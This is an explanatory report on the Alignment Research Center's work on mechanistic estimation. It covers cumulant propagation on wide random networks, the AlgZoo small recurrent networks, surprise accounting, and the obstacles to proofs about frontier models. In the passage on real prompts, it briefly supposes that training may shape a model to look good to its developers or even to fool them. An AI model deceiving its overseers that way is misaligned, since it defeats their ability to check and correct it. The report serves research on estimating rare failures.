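They proposed looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. Each new argument can change the estimate, as the facts about divisibility did. Their main open problem was whether such a program could use valid arguments without being misled by spurious ones. The twin primes show why this is hard, since mentioning only divisibility by 2 is accurate but moves the estimate further from the truth.

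The Alignment Forum post *steelmanning heuristic arguments* objects that ARC wants to merge statistical arguments and chains of logic into one formalism when the two are entirely separate.

### Treating unexplained error as random

The same default can replace the worst case for structureless error. In the earlier example, the right answer leads by 5 logits and there are 10,000 unexplained contributions of 0.01 each. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. If we instead presume that the signs are random, we estimate the chance of a wrong answer at one in 3.5 million. If we then learn that 52.5% of the contributions are negative, we raise that estimate to about a half.

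Treating the remainder matrices as random gives an estimate of the attention error in the max-of-four network that is far closer to the true value than the guaranteed upper bound is. But the estimate is below the true error, so it is not a valid upper bound.

Estimates are especially unreliable for a network that someone selected to defeat them. If random signs erase the lead once in 3.5 million tries, anyone who generates a few million sets of signs and keeps the worst will probably find one that erases it, even though the estimate for that set would still be one in 3.5 million. Training also selects weights for their effect on the loss, and may line up contributions that the estimate treats as unrelated.

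ARC claims that when the presumption of independence fails badly, there is a reason, and that adding the reason as an argument would repair the estimate. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that most practicing mathematicians and physicists believe some form of this, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the *no-coincidence principle*. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, physicists will look for an explanation and expect to find one.

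### Matching random sampling

The obvious alternative to a mechanistic estimate is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses this method as the baseline for mechanistic estimates to beat. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimate is always at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

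ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic." Michael Winer, a researcher there, describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. In his example, each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to find the average value.

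If we check 1,000 of these numbers and find 520 with a value of +1 and 480 with −1, sampling would put the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and unrelated to the others. The checked values are then no evidence about the rest, which we expect to sum to zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or almost exactly zero. This is much closer to the truth. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total of all the values grows hardly faster than it would for coin tosses, and the average of a billion coin tosses is typically about 0.00003 away from zero.

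If every value were +1, the same estimate would be very inaccurate, even after a thousand checks had all returned +1. ARC's view is that there would then be a short explanation for the pattern, and that the estimator would need it as input.

The full principle therefore includes an explanation. For any kind of network there should be an estimator, and for any weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε:

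```
time taken ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time for one run of the network)
average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (average variance of the output)
```

These are the time and error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. So far, nothing stops the explanation from just containing the answer. ARC closes this loophole by splitting the input into two parts. The estimator has to average over one part while the other is fixed at a random value, and the fixed part has too many possible values for a short explanation to list all the answers.

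People don't have to understand the explanation. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be about as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible, with an algorithm reading them instead of a person. The proofs for max-of-four, by contrast, relied on what researchers had understood.

ARC's case for the principle is mostly intuitive. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 50% for how often it outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only needs to specify which bits matter, because the estimator can check all 1,024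 combinations in less time than the sampling would take.

The conjecture is bold. In an example from later ARC work, it implies that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Following a distribution through a layer

ARC's main tool for estimating what a network does is *cumulant propagation*. It carries approximate statistics from layer to layer that describe how the neurons' values are distributed over all inputs, whereas bound propagation carries guaranteed ranges.

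The statistics are called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far the neurons' distribution is from normal.

To follow one step by hand, take a neuron whose input has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, so the mean of the output is:

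```
∫ z × e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz,  z from 0 to ∞   =   1/√(2π)   ≈   0.399
```

The average of the squared output is 0.5, half that of the input, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. The third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, is 0.326.

Now suppose a neuron in the next layer takes one such output and subtracts half of another, independent one. The cumulants of this sum follow exactly:

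```
mean            = 0.399 × (1 − 0.5)     = 0.199
variance        = 0.341 × (1² + 0.5²)   = 0.426
third cumulant  = 0.326 × (1³ − 0.5³)   = 0.286
```

The calculation becomes approximate at the next ReLU, because these three numbers don't fully determine the distribution. If we treat the sum as a bell curve with this mean and variance, the estimated mean after the ReLU is 0.372. Including the third cumulant changes the estimate to 0.359, which is closer to the true mean of 0.323.

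An error of 11% is large, but a combination of only two outputs is far from a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs with random weights. That brings the sum much closer to a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants describe it well.

### Wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published an algorithm that beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). It estimates the average output of a particular network over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm starts from the exact cumulants of the input, up to a chosen order K. At each matrix it updates the cumulants using the weights, as in the example, and at each ReLU it uses an approximate formula that drops the higher-order terms. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

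Dropping terms is safe only if they are small. For two different neurons in a network of width n, the covariance is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for a width of 256, so terms with high powers of it almost vanish. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink with width, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues use a more accurate method to calculate terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes part of the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

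Sampling takes 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, and each run takes about n² operations per layer. The theorem compares the algorithm with this:

```
random sampling:      about n²/ε² operations
cumulant propagation: about n/ε² operations
```

Storing the cumulants in a factorized form, which takes less space, saves a factor of n. Without this, the algorithm only matches sampling.

The theorem requires the weights to be independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, and the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows. The required error can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n, and the factor of n also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to other functions with more work. The theorem bounds the average error over random choices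 of weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any one network.

The result also doesn't specify a sufficient width, so the experiments tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They used about 17 billion samples per network to get the true averages. With two hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the algorithm became less efficient than sampling when K reached 4.

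Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If so, going from two hidden layers to eight raises this bound by a factor of 4^K, or 256 when K is 4. A wider network would reduce the error again, but they don't know whether any mechanistic estimate can match sampling when the depth keeps growing or the network is narrow.

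These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, attributes this to a lack of optimization for real hardware.

### Rare events and training

ARC is most interested in events too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the disaster once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Anyone who knows about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

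To test their algorithm on rare events in random networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They compared the algorithm, with K = 3, to sampling with 5,695 runs, which takes a similar amount of computation.

For an event with a probability of one in 570,000, a sample of about 5,700 contains no examples 99% of the time, so the estimate is zero. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at such probabilities, and it beat all the other methods tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. Earlier methods that use a model's internals had also beaten naive sampling at estimating rare outputs, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*.

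The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so researchers can train a network by adjusting its weights to improve its estimated performance. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, without running either on any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

They hope to train models to avoid a catastrophe that never occurs in the training data. Ordinary training can't penalize an event it never samples, but a good enough estimate would include the event's probability, so training on the estimate could lower it. So far this is only a proposal. The experiment used tiny networks and a simple measure of how well one network imitates the other.

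### Deeper networks and a stronger conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a contest with the platform AIcrowd to find better methods for deep networks, offering at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best one to be mechanistic (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Those in the final phase, which closed in October 2026, had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

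Two contestants' reports suggest that sampling and similar methods are hard to beat at these depths. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry that runs every network on the same carefully chosen inputs. It scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference, but it isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that those inputs are representative. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a final-phase entry that weights a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. The mixture did better than either part alone. Both entries rely on running the network, though neither report gives the contest's final ranking.

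ARC also had a setback in its theoretical work. Its researchers had hoped that a mechanistic estimate could always do slightly better than sampling. With N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the total error over all N grows without limit, in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimate always has a finite total error.

This would have been useful because the condition is purely formal. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could have searched for estimators with a finite sum without first defining "mechanistic". ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula.

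On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up a value. They verified the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean. The version that counts all computation is very likely false too, though disproving it might require assuming that certain problems are hard for computers.

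The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues say it made them slightly less confident in that principle and reduced their hope of finding a simple formal substitute by more. The substitute was already flawed, since some methods that run the network on evenly spread inputs also have a finite sum. The project took about a person-year, and they now consider it a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI would soon be good at such problems.

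### What training adds

Random weights are the easy case because the presumption of independence holds for them by construction. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose A and B are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and C is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all their covariances are zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances will estimate the average of A × B × C as zero, but the product is always 1. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this case. However, a trained network might have important relationships among five neurons or fifty, and a layer of 256 neurons contains almost nine billion sets of five.

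The estimator therefore needs *advice* about which relationships matter. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, plus a random part. In one version Hilton describes, the advice would specify a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it. Each training step would update this distribution. He doesn't think the idea quite works as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and a good description of the weights might then give little information about the scrambled result.

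In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation doesn't work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC's alternative approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The remaining difficulty was summing an infinite series of terms quickly enough.

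The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. Winer thinks researchers can estimate this distribution from samples, as long as they analyze the model itself mechanistically. Training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way.

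A good explanation may also be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Winer says that if someone could disguise a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Nobody could find a short explanation by examining the network, but the matching sampling principle could still be true, because it requires only that one exists.

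ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This record would also show whether someone had generated millions of networks and kept an unlucky one, which the weights alone might not reveal. In a second version of ARC's principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes about as much time. If this version is right, training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

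This requires more than the no-coincidence principle, since an explanation has to be about as easy to find as the behavior it explains. Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations exist but gives less than even odds that finding them is this easy. He points out that nobody can analyze GPT-5.6's weights to predict how often it will solve math problems from a simple random distribution, although anyone can measure this by running it. ARC has little evidence from much simpler networks either. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't have a single nontrivial example of learned structure that it fully understood.

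## The smallest trained networks that remain unexplained

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo to give researchers trained networks that look small enough to explain completely. The collection contains transformers and recurrent networks that ARC trained on four kinds of simple task, and they range from 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. The next largest network it has studied closely has 432, and ARC couldn't finish explaining it.

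### Finding the second-largest number

Both of these networks, and a smaller one with 10 parameters, take a list of numbers and should output the position of the second largest. For 3, 1, 5, 4, the correct output is the fourth position. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, so nobody can test every possible input.

A *recurrent network* reads the numbers one at a time. Its memory is a short list of activations called the *hidden state*, which it updates after each number. With h for the hidden state, x for the next number, and A, B and C for three weight matrices:

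```
h starts at zero
new h  = ReLU( A h + B x )     once for each number
logits = C h                   after the last number
```

The network uses the same A and B at every step. With 16 neurons and ten numbers, A has 256 weights, B has 16 and C has 160, for a total of 432 weights.

### Ten parameters, region by region

The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and takes two numbers as input, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a set of weights that identifies its position perfectly. With those weights, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the numbers 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0. The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

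The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. As long as the same neurons stay on, its calculation is linear. The first number can be positive or negative, and after the second number either one neuron is on, or the other, or both. That makes six regions, and in each of them the lead of the second position over the first has the form:

```
lead = a x₁ − b x₂,   with a and b positive
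```

In four of the regions, the lead always has the right sign. The other two contain all the near-ties, and there a and b should be equal so that the lead is positive exactly when the second number is smaller. In the trained network, a and b differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong when the two numbers are almost the same.

If we plot the two numbers as a point, all directions from the origin are equally likely. The mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line where the numbers are equal. This leaves a thin wedge of wrong answers on each side of the origin. Together the wedges cover 1/2,048 of a radian of the full 2π, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

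### Counting coincidences

ARC uses *surprise accounting* to judge whether an explanation like this is complete. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences the explanation leaves unexplained and those it relies on. A coincidence with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/2,048 adds 11.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, that result is as surprising as 256 coin flips in a row landing heads.

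| Explanation | Bits it relies on | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match up in a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each TRUE much less surprising. At first, the pattern of NOT gates removes barely more surprise than describing it adds. But it leads to the last explanation, which is a proof, since either a statement or its negation is always true. ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so there was no further pattern to find.

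ARC defines *full understanding* of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimization supplied by training. This number measures how much training narrowed down the choice of weights. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained network, training supplied 40 bits.

The explanation of the 10-parameter network relies on about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in A was larger or smaller than 1, which takes 14 bits. Comparing a with b in the four easy regions takes another 4. Finding them equal to within one part in 2,048 in the other two regions takes 22. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost nothing is left unexplained.

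ARC says this total plausibly matches the optimization, since training probably had to make a and b almost equal. Nobody has measured the optimization, so this is a judgment. The total also depends on which alternatives we consider. The OR gate adds one bit to the total only if we assume that the only alternative was an AND gate.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could have gone through the network's regions one by one, but didn't think that would adequately explain a network this deep. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and every region adds to the surprise.

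ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the computation and the surprise. This gave two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of compute. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC also added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that the method amounts to full understanding, but it led to a hand-built network with an accuracy of 99.99%.

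### Where the explanation stops

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Many of these can't occur, but there are still far too many to check one by one. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognizable functions.

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2's new value is the old sum of the two neurons. Neuron 4's new value is the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For 3, 1, 5, 4, they would go through these values:

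| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, and neuron 2 alone gives the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent.

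These *leave-one-out maximums* reveal the second-largest number. In the example, leaving out the 5 gives a maximum of 4, while leaving out any other number gives 5. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one.

ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The five it identified have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are connected much more densely. ARC's descriptions of the five are approximate, and it didn't work out the effect of the errors. The errors are larger for more complex neurons, such as Neuron 1, which combines the outputs of the other four identified neurons.

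The resulting explanation covers only part of the mechanism and gives no estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC therefore challenged other researchers to estimate that accuracy mechanistically and do as well as random sampling with the same compute. As with the 32-parameter network, the method has to work on average over noisy copies of the network, or preferably over networks trained from different random starting points. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, although it expects full understanding to be even harder.

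Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. After 20 runs, the estimated accuracy is typically off by 4.7 percentage points, and after 2,000 runs by about 0.5. An explanation that described only how the network finds the right answer would predict 100% accuracy, which is also off by 4.7 points, the same as a typical estimate from 20 runs.

### Attempts by readers

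Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on ARC's post. One approximated the behavior of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these neurons, though closer to 95% for some subsets. This reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce that behavior and hadn't looked at large parts of the network, including those that track the second-largest number's position.

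The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. Ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so few of them seem to be redundant. When Keane set every input except the largest two to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%, so the other eight inputs must be causing the mistakes.

Keane also found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the output matrix converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes inputs where the largest number comes first from those where the second largest does.

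Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. An estimate that uses the size of the shift measured on sampled inputs assumes that the other inputs behave the same way. ARC's rules for mechanistic estimates forbid this assumption, even for a single pair of neurons.

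Keane partly did this. Once we know which ReLUs are on at each step, the network's remaining steps merge into a single matrix, and the pattern of ReLUs was fairly stable. Keane calculated such a matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. But the calculation includes only those two numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on inputs like that. To predict an accuracy of 95.3%, the calculation would have to include the other eight numbers.

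As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own progress since January has mostly been on problems without learned structure. For example, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a random point satisfies a set of random inequalities. Winer said in June that ARC fully understood no nontrivial example of learned structure, which suggests that he considers the 10- and 32-parameter networks either trivial or not fully understood.

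### Why 432 parameters can be harder than 212,000

The modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues explained are almost 500 times as large, but they are much more regular. Because of their symmetry, one calculation covers every pair of numbers.

Finding the second-largest number is also a symmetrical task, since rearranging the inputs only moves the answer. But a recurrent network can't easily treat all positions alike, because it reads the first number nine steps before the last. Keane needed a separate matrix for each pair of positions, and the matrices had quite different properties depending on which of the two numbers came first.

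The network is also deeper than its parameter count suggests. It applies the same 256 weights at every step, so the first number's effect can pass through ten ReLUs in a row, compared with one in the addition networks. Small errors in an explanation therefore have many more chances to grow.

Much of the difference, though, comes from what researchers demand of an explanation. Yip and colleagues didn't derive the accuracy of any network. Nobody seems to have applied surprise accounting to the addition networks, so it isn't clear whether they would count as fully understood.

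The max-of-four network is a fairer comparison, because the Alignment Research Center has produced a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do. The max-of-four network has 19 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network in the challenge, and it is almost perfect, so a description of how it finds the maximum already gives nearly the right accuracy. The 432-parameter network is wrong on about one input in 21, so an explanation must also account for its mistakes.

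There may also be no neat rule to find. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a similar puzzle that predates *AlgZoo*, in which the task was to recover the rule behind a small transformer's training labels. The solvers worked out how the network assigns labels, but argued that recovering the original rule would be intractable because the network hadn't learned it.

### Are small networks unusually tangled?

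The hand-built network needs 22 neurons, but the trained one has only 16, so each of its neurons may have to perform several functions. A larger network might have enough neurons to keep those functions separate. If so, we could infer little about language models from the difficulty of explaining the 16-neuron network.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata gives some reason to think early test cases can mislead researchers. InceptionV1, an image classifier that shaped the field's early views, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata attributes to problems with its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

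But those improvements left the classifier's size and training data unchanged, so they are evidence about architecture and don't show that small networks are more tangled than large ones. Knowing what individual neurons do is also a much lower standard than ARC's. The first five neurons in the 432-parameter network are about as easy to interpret as neurons get, but ARC still couldn't estimate the network's accuracy.

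Small networks are also at a disadvantage because the estimates that beat sampling on random networks need wide layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width. The ratio is 0.008 for their networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but about 0.6 for a 16-neuron network run for ten steps. Their conjecture is about random weights that differ from layer to layer, so it may not apply here. Still, a network of this size could have too many regions to check and be too narrow for statistical approximations to work well.

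ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The argument works if the goal is a method that can explain whatever training produces. It is weaker as a claim about language models, because they may find the second-largest number in a more orderly way than a recurrent network with 16 neurons does.

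Researchers could help settle this by training recurrent networks with 22, 50 or 200 neurons on the same ten numbers and checking whether the leave-one-out maximums become easier to find and whether estimates of the accuracy improve. These networks would take very little compute to train, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

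## What a proof about a frontier model would require

Researchers who study toy networks start with several advantages that nobody has with a frontier model.

| Ingredient | Max-of-four network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 16.8 million possible inputs | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens |
| Depth | One attention step | Dozens of layers with attention and MLPs |
| Inputs | Every list is equally likely | No formula for what people type |
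| Right answer | The largest number | No formula for "harmless" |
| Labor | A small team and one explanation | Far more mechanisms than a team could study by hand |

### Computation

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is more than any computer will ever be able to run a model on.

A check that used each weight once would take very little computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, so one pass over all the weights takes about as much computation as processing 27 tokens. Gross told AXRP that the target is a proof whose length is the number of weights plus the number of data points. Running a model on a dataset takes roughly the product of the two. Running Kimi on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 10²⁴ multiplications, while a proof of the target length would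 take about 13 trillion steps.

A large developer has enough compute for the 10²⁴. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so anyone who can train a model on a dataset can also compute its average loss on that dataset by brute force. But the result doesn't guarantee anything about other text.

Long prompts and large vocabularies are only part of the difficulty. The number of steps in the cubic proof from Gross and colleagues grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the proof would take about 10²¹ steps, fewer than the brute-force run over the dataset, and would cover all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. But it works only for a network with a single attention step that finds one token and copies it.

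*Interactions between crosscoder features* has the most developed plan for language models, but Gross acknowledged that it might take at least as much computation as brute force. As he described it on AXRP, the proof has to check how each pair of features interacts, and each check takes about as much computation as running the model once. With 10 trillion tokens of data, this takes less computation than brute force only if the crosscoder has fewer than about 3 million features. The proof also has to include the crosscoder's encoding of the whole dataset, so someone must first run the model on all of it, and only the person checking the proof could save any work.

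Gross expects a proof to skip near-duplicates, such as two capitalizations of a word that a model treats the same way. He thinks most existing explanations more complicated than this would make the bound vacuous.

### More than one layer

The accuracy proofs for max-of-four and for shuffles cover one-layer networks. The slides from Topos Institute propose induction heads as the next toy model for learning how to stop worst-case errors from growing exponentially with depth.

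An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and has just reached "Marie" again, the head raises the logit of "Curie." *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that these heads form during training just as models suddenly get better at using earlier parts of a text. It also suggests that the heads account for most of this ability in large models too, but calls its evidence for this preliminary and indirect.

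Induction heads are a good test because they need depth. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. Two layers with one head each are enough. The head in the first layer marks every position with the token just before it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head in the second layer attends from the second "Marie" to the position marked "Marie," which holds "Curie," and copies that token.

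In the max-of-four network, we could multiply out the matrices in advance and get a fixed table of attention scores. That doesn't work for the second head here, because its scores depend on where the first head attended, which changes with the text.

An invented example shows how this weakens a bound. In a text of 1,000 tokens, suppose the second head gives each position a score of 10 times the share of "Marie" in its mark. With perfect marks, "Curie" scores 10, every other position scores 0, and softmax gives "Curie" about 96% of the attention. Suppose instead that we can prove only that the first head puts at least 90% of its attention on the preceding token. In the worst case, the score of "Curie" drops to 9, and the stray 10% at every other position lands on "Marie," so those positions all score 1. The guaranteed attention on "Curie" falls to 75%. If we can prove only 80% for the first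 head, it falls to 29%, and the bound for any third layer that relies on the second head has to start from that 29%.

A better bound would require knowing where the stray attention goes. Nobody appears to have published a compact proof for an induction head, so it isn't known whether explaining how the two heads work together would be enough.

A frontier model also has components that these toy networks lack. The crosscoder paper gives an explicit error formula only for MLPs. For LayerNorm, it just mentions the option of training networks without it. It makes some progress on attention by splitting the activations at each position into their average over the dataset and a part specific to the text. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it has four terms:

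- average × average, which shows whether the head prefers nearby tokens or attends to the whole text
- average query × specific key, which picks out tokens that attract attention wherever the head is looking from
- specific query × average key, which mostly disappears because it adds nearly the same amount to every score
- specific × specific, which depends on particular pairs of features

One can calculate the strength of every feature pair in advance. In the example the paper plots, one pair is much stronger than all the others, so a short list of pairs might describe a head well. The paper has no comparable analysis of what the head then copies.

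Ladner and Althoff's plan to verify each block separately would avoid tracking errors through the whole model, and the number of checks would grow only in proportion to the number of blocks. If a block's outputs fall outside the region assumed for the next one, the verifier can spend longer computing a tighter bound, or the researcher can widen the next region, which may cause the same problem at a later block. The developer can also retrain a block to make it less sensitive. Retraining may be the most effective option, but the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

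### Real prompts

A proof about average performance needs an input distribution. Making every sequence of tokens equally likely, as in max-of-four, would be useless for a language model because almost all such sequences are gibberish. If about 23 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, there are roughly 10¹³⁶² plausible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is one in 10³⁶³⁸ of all sequences of that length. A model could fail on every plausible text and still have an almost perfect average.

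Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, would estimate the distribution of real prompts from samples. In his simplest example, the input is a single number from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. He estimates the mean from the samples, then calculates the model's average output from its weights.

Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and true mean 0, and a model fails whenever its input is above 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. If we run the model on 1,000 samples, we expect one or two failures, and the estimated failure rate is typically off by 86% of the true rate. If we instead use the same samples to estimate the mean, and calculate the failure rate from it, the typical error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 70 times as much data to be as accurate.

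The improvement comes from assuming the distribution is normal. If one input in 1,000 comes from a second group centered on 4, the true failure rate is 0.22%, and there is a 37% chance that our 1,000 samples include none from that group. Winer suggests much richer families of distributions for real data, such as those an image generator or similar model can produce, but rare kinds of input will be hard to learn from samples whichever family is used. ARC has spent little time on the problem, though Winer thinks it now consists of well-defined technical questions.

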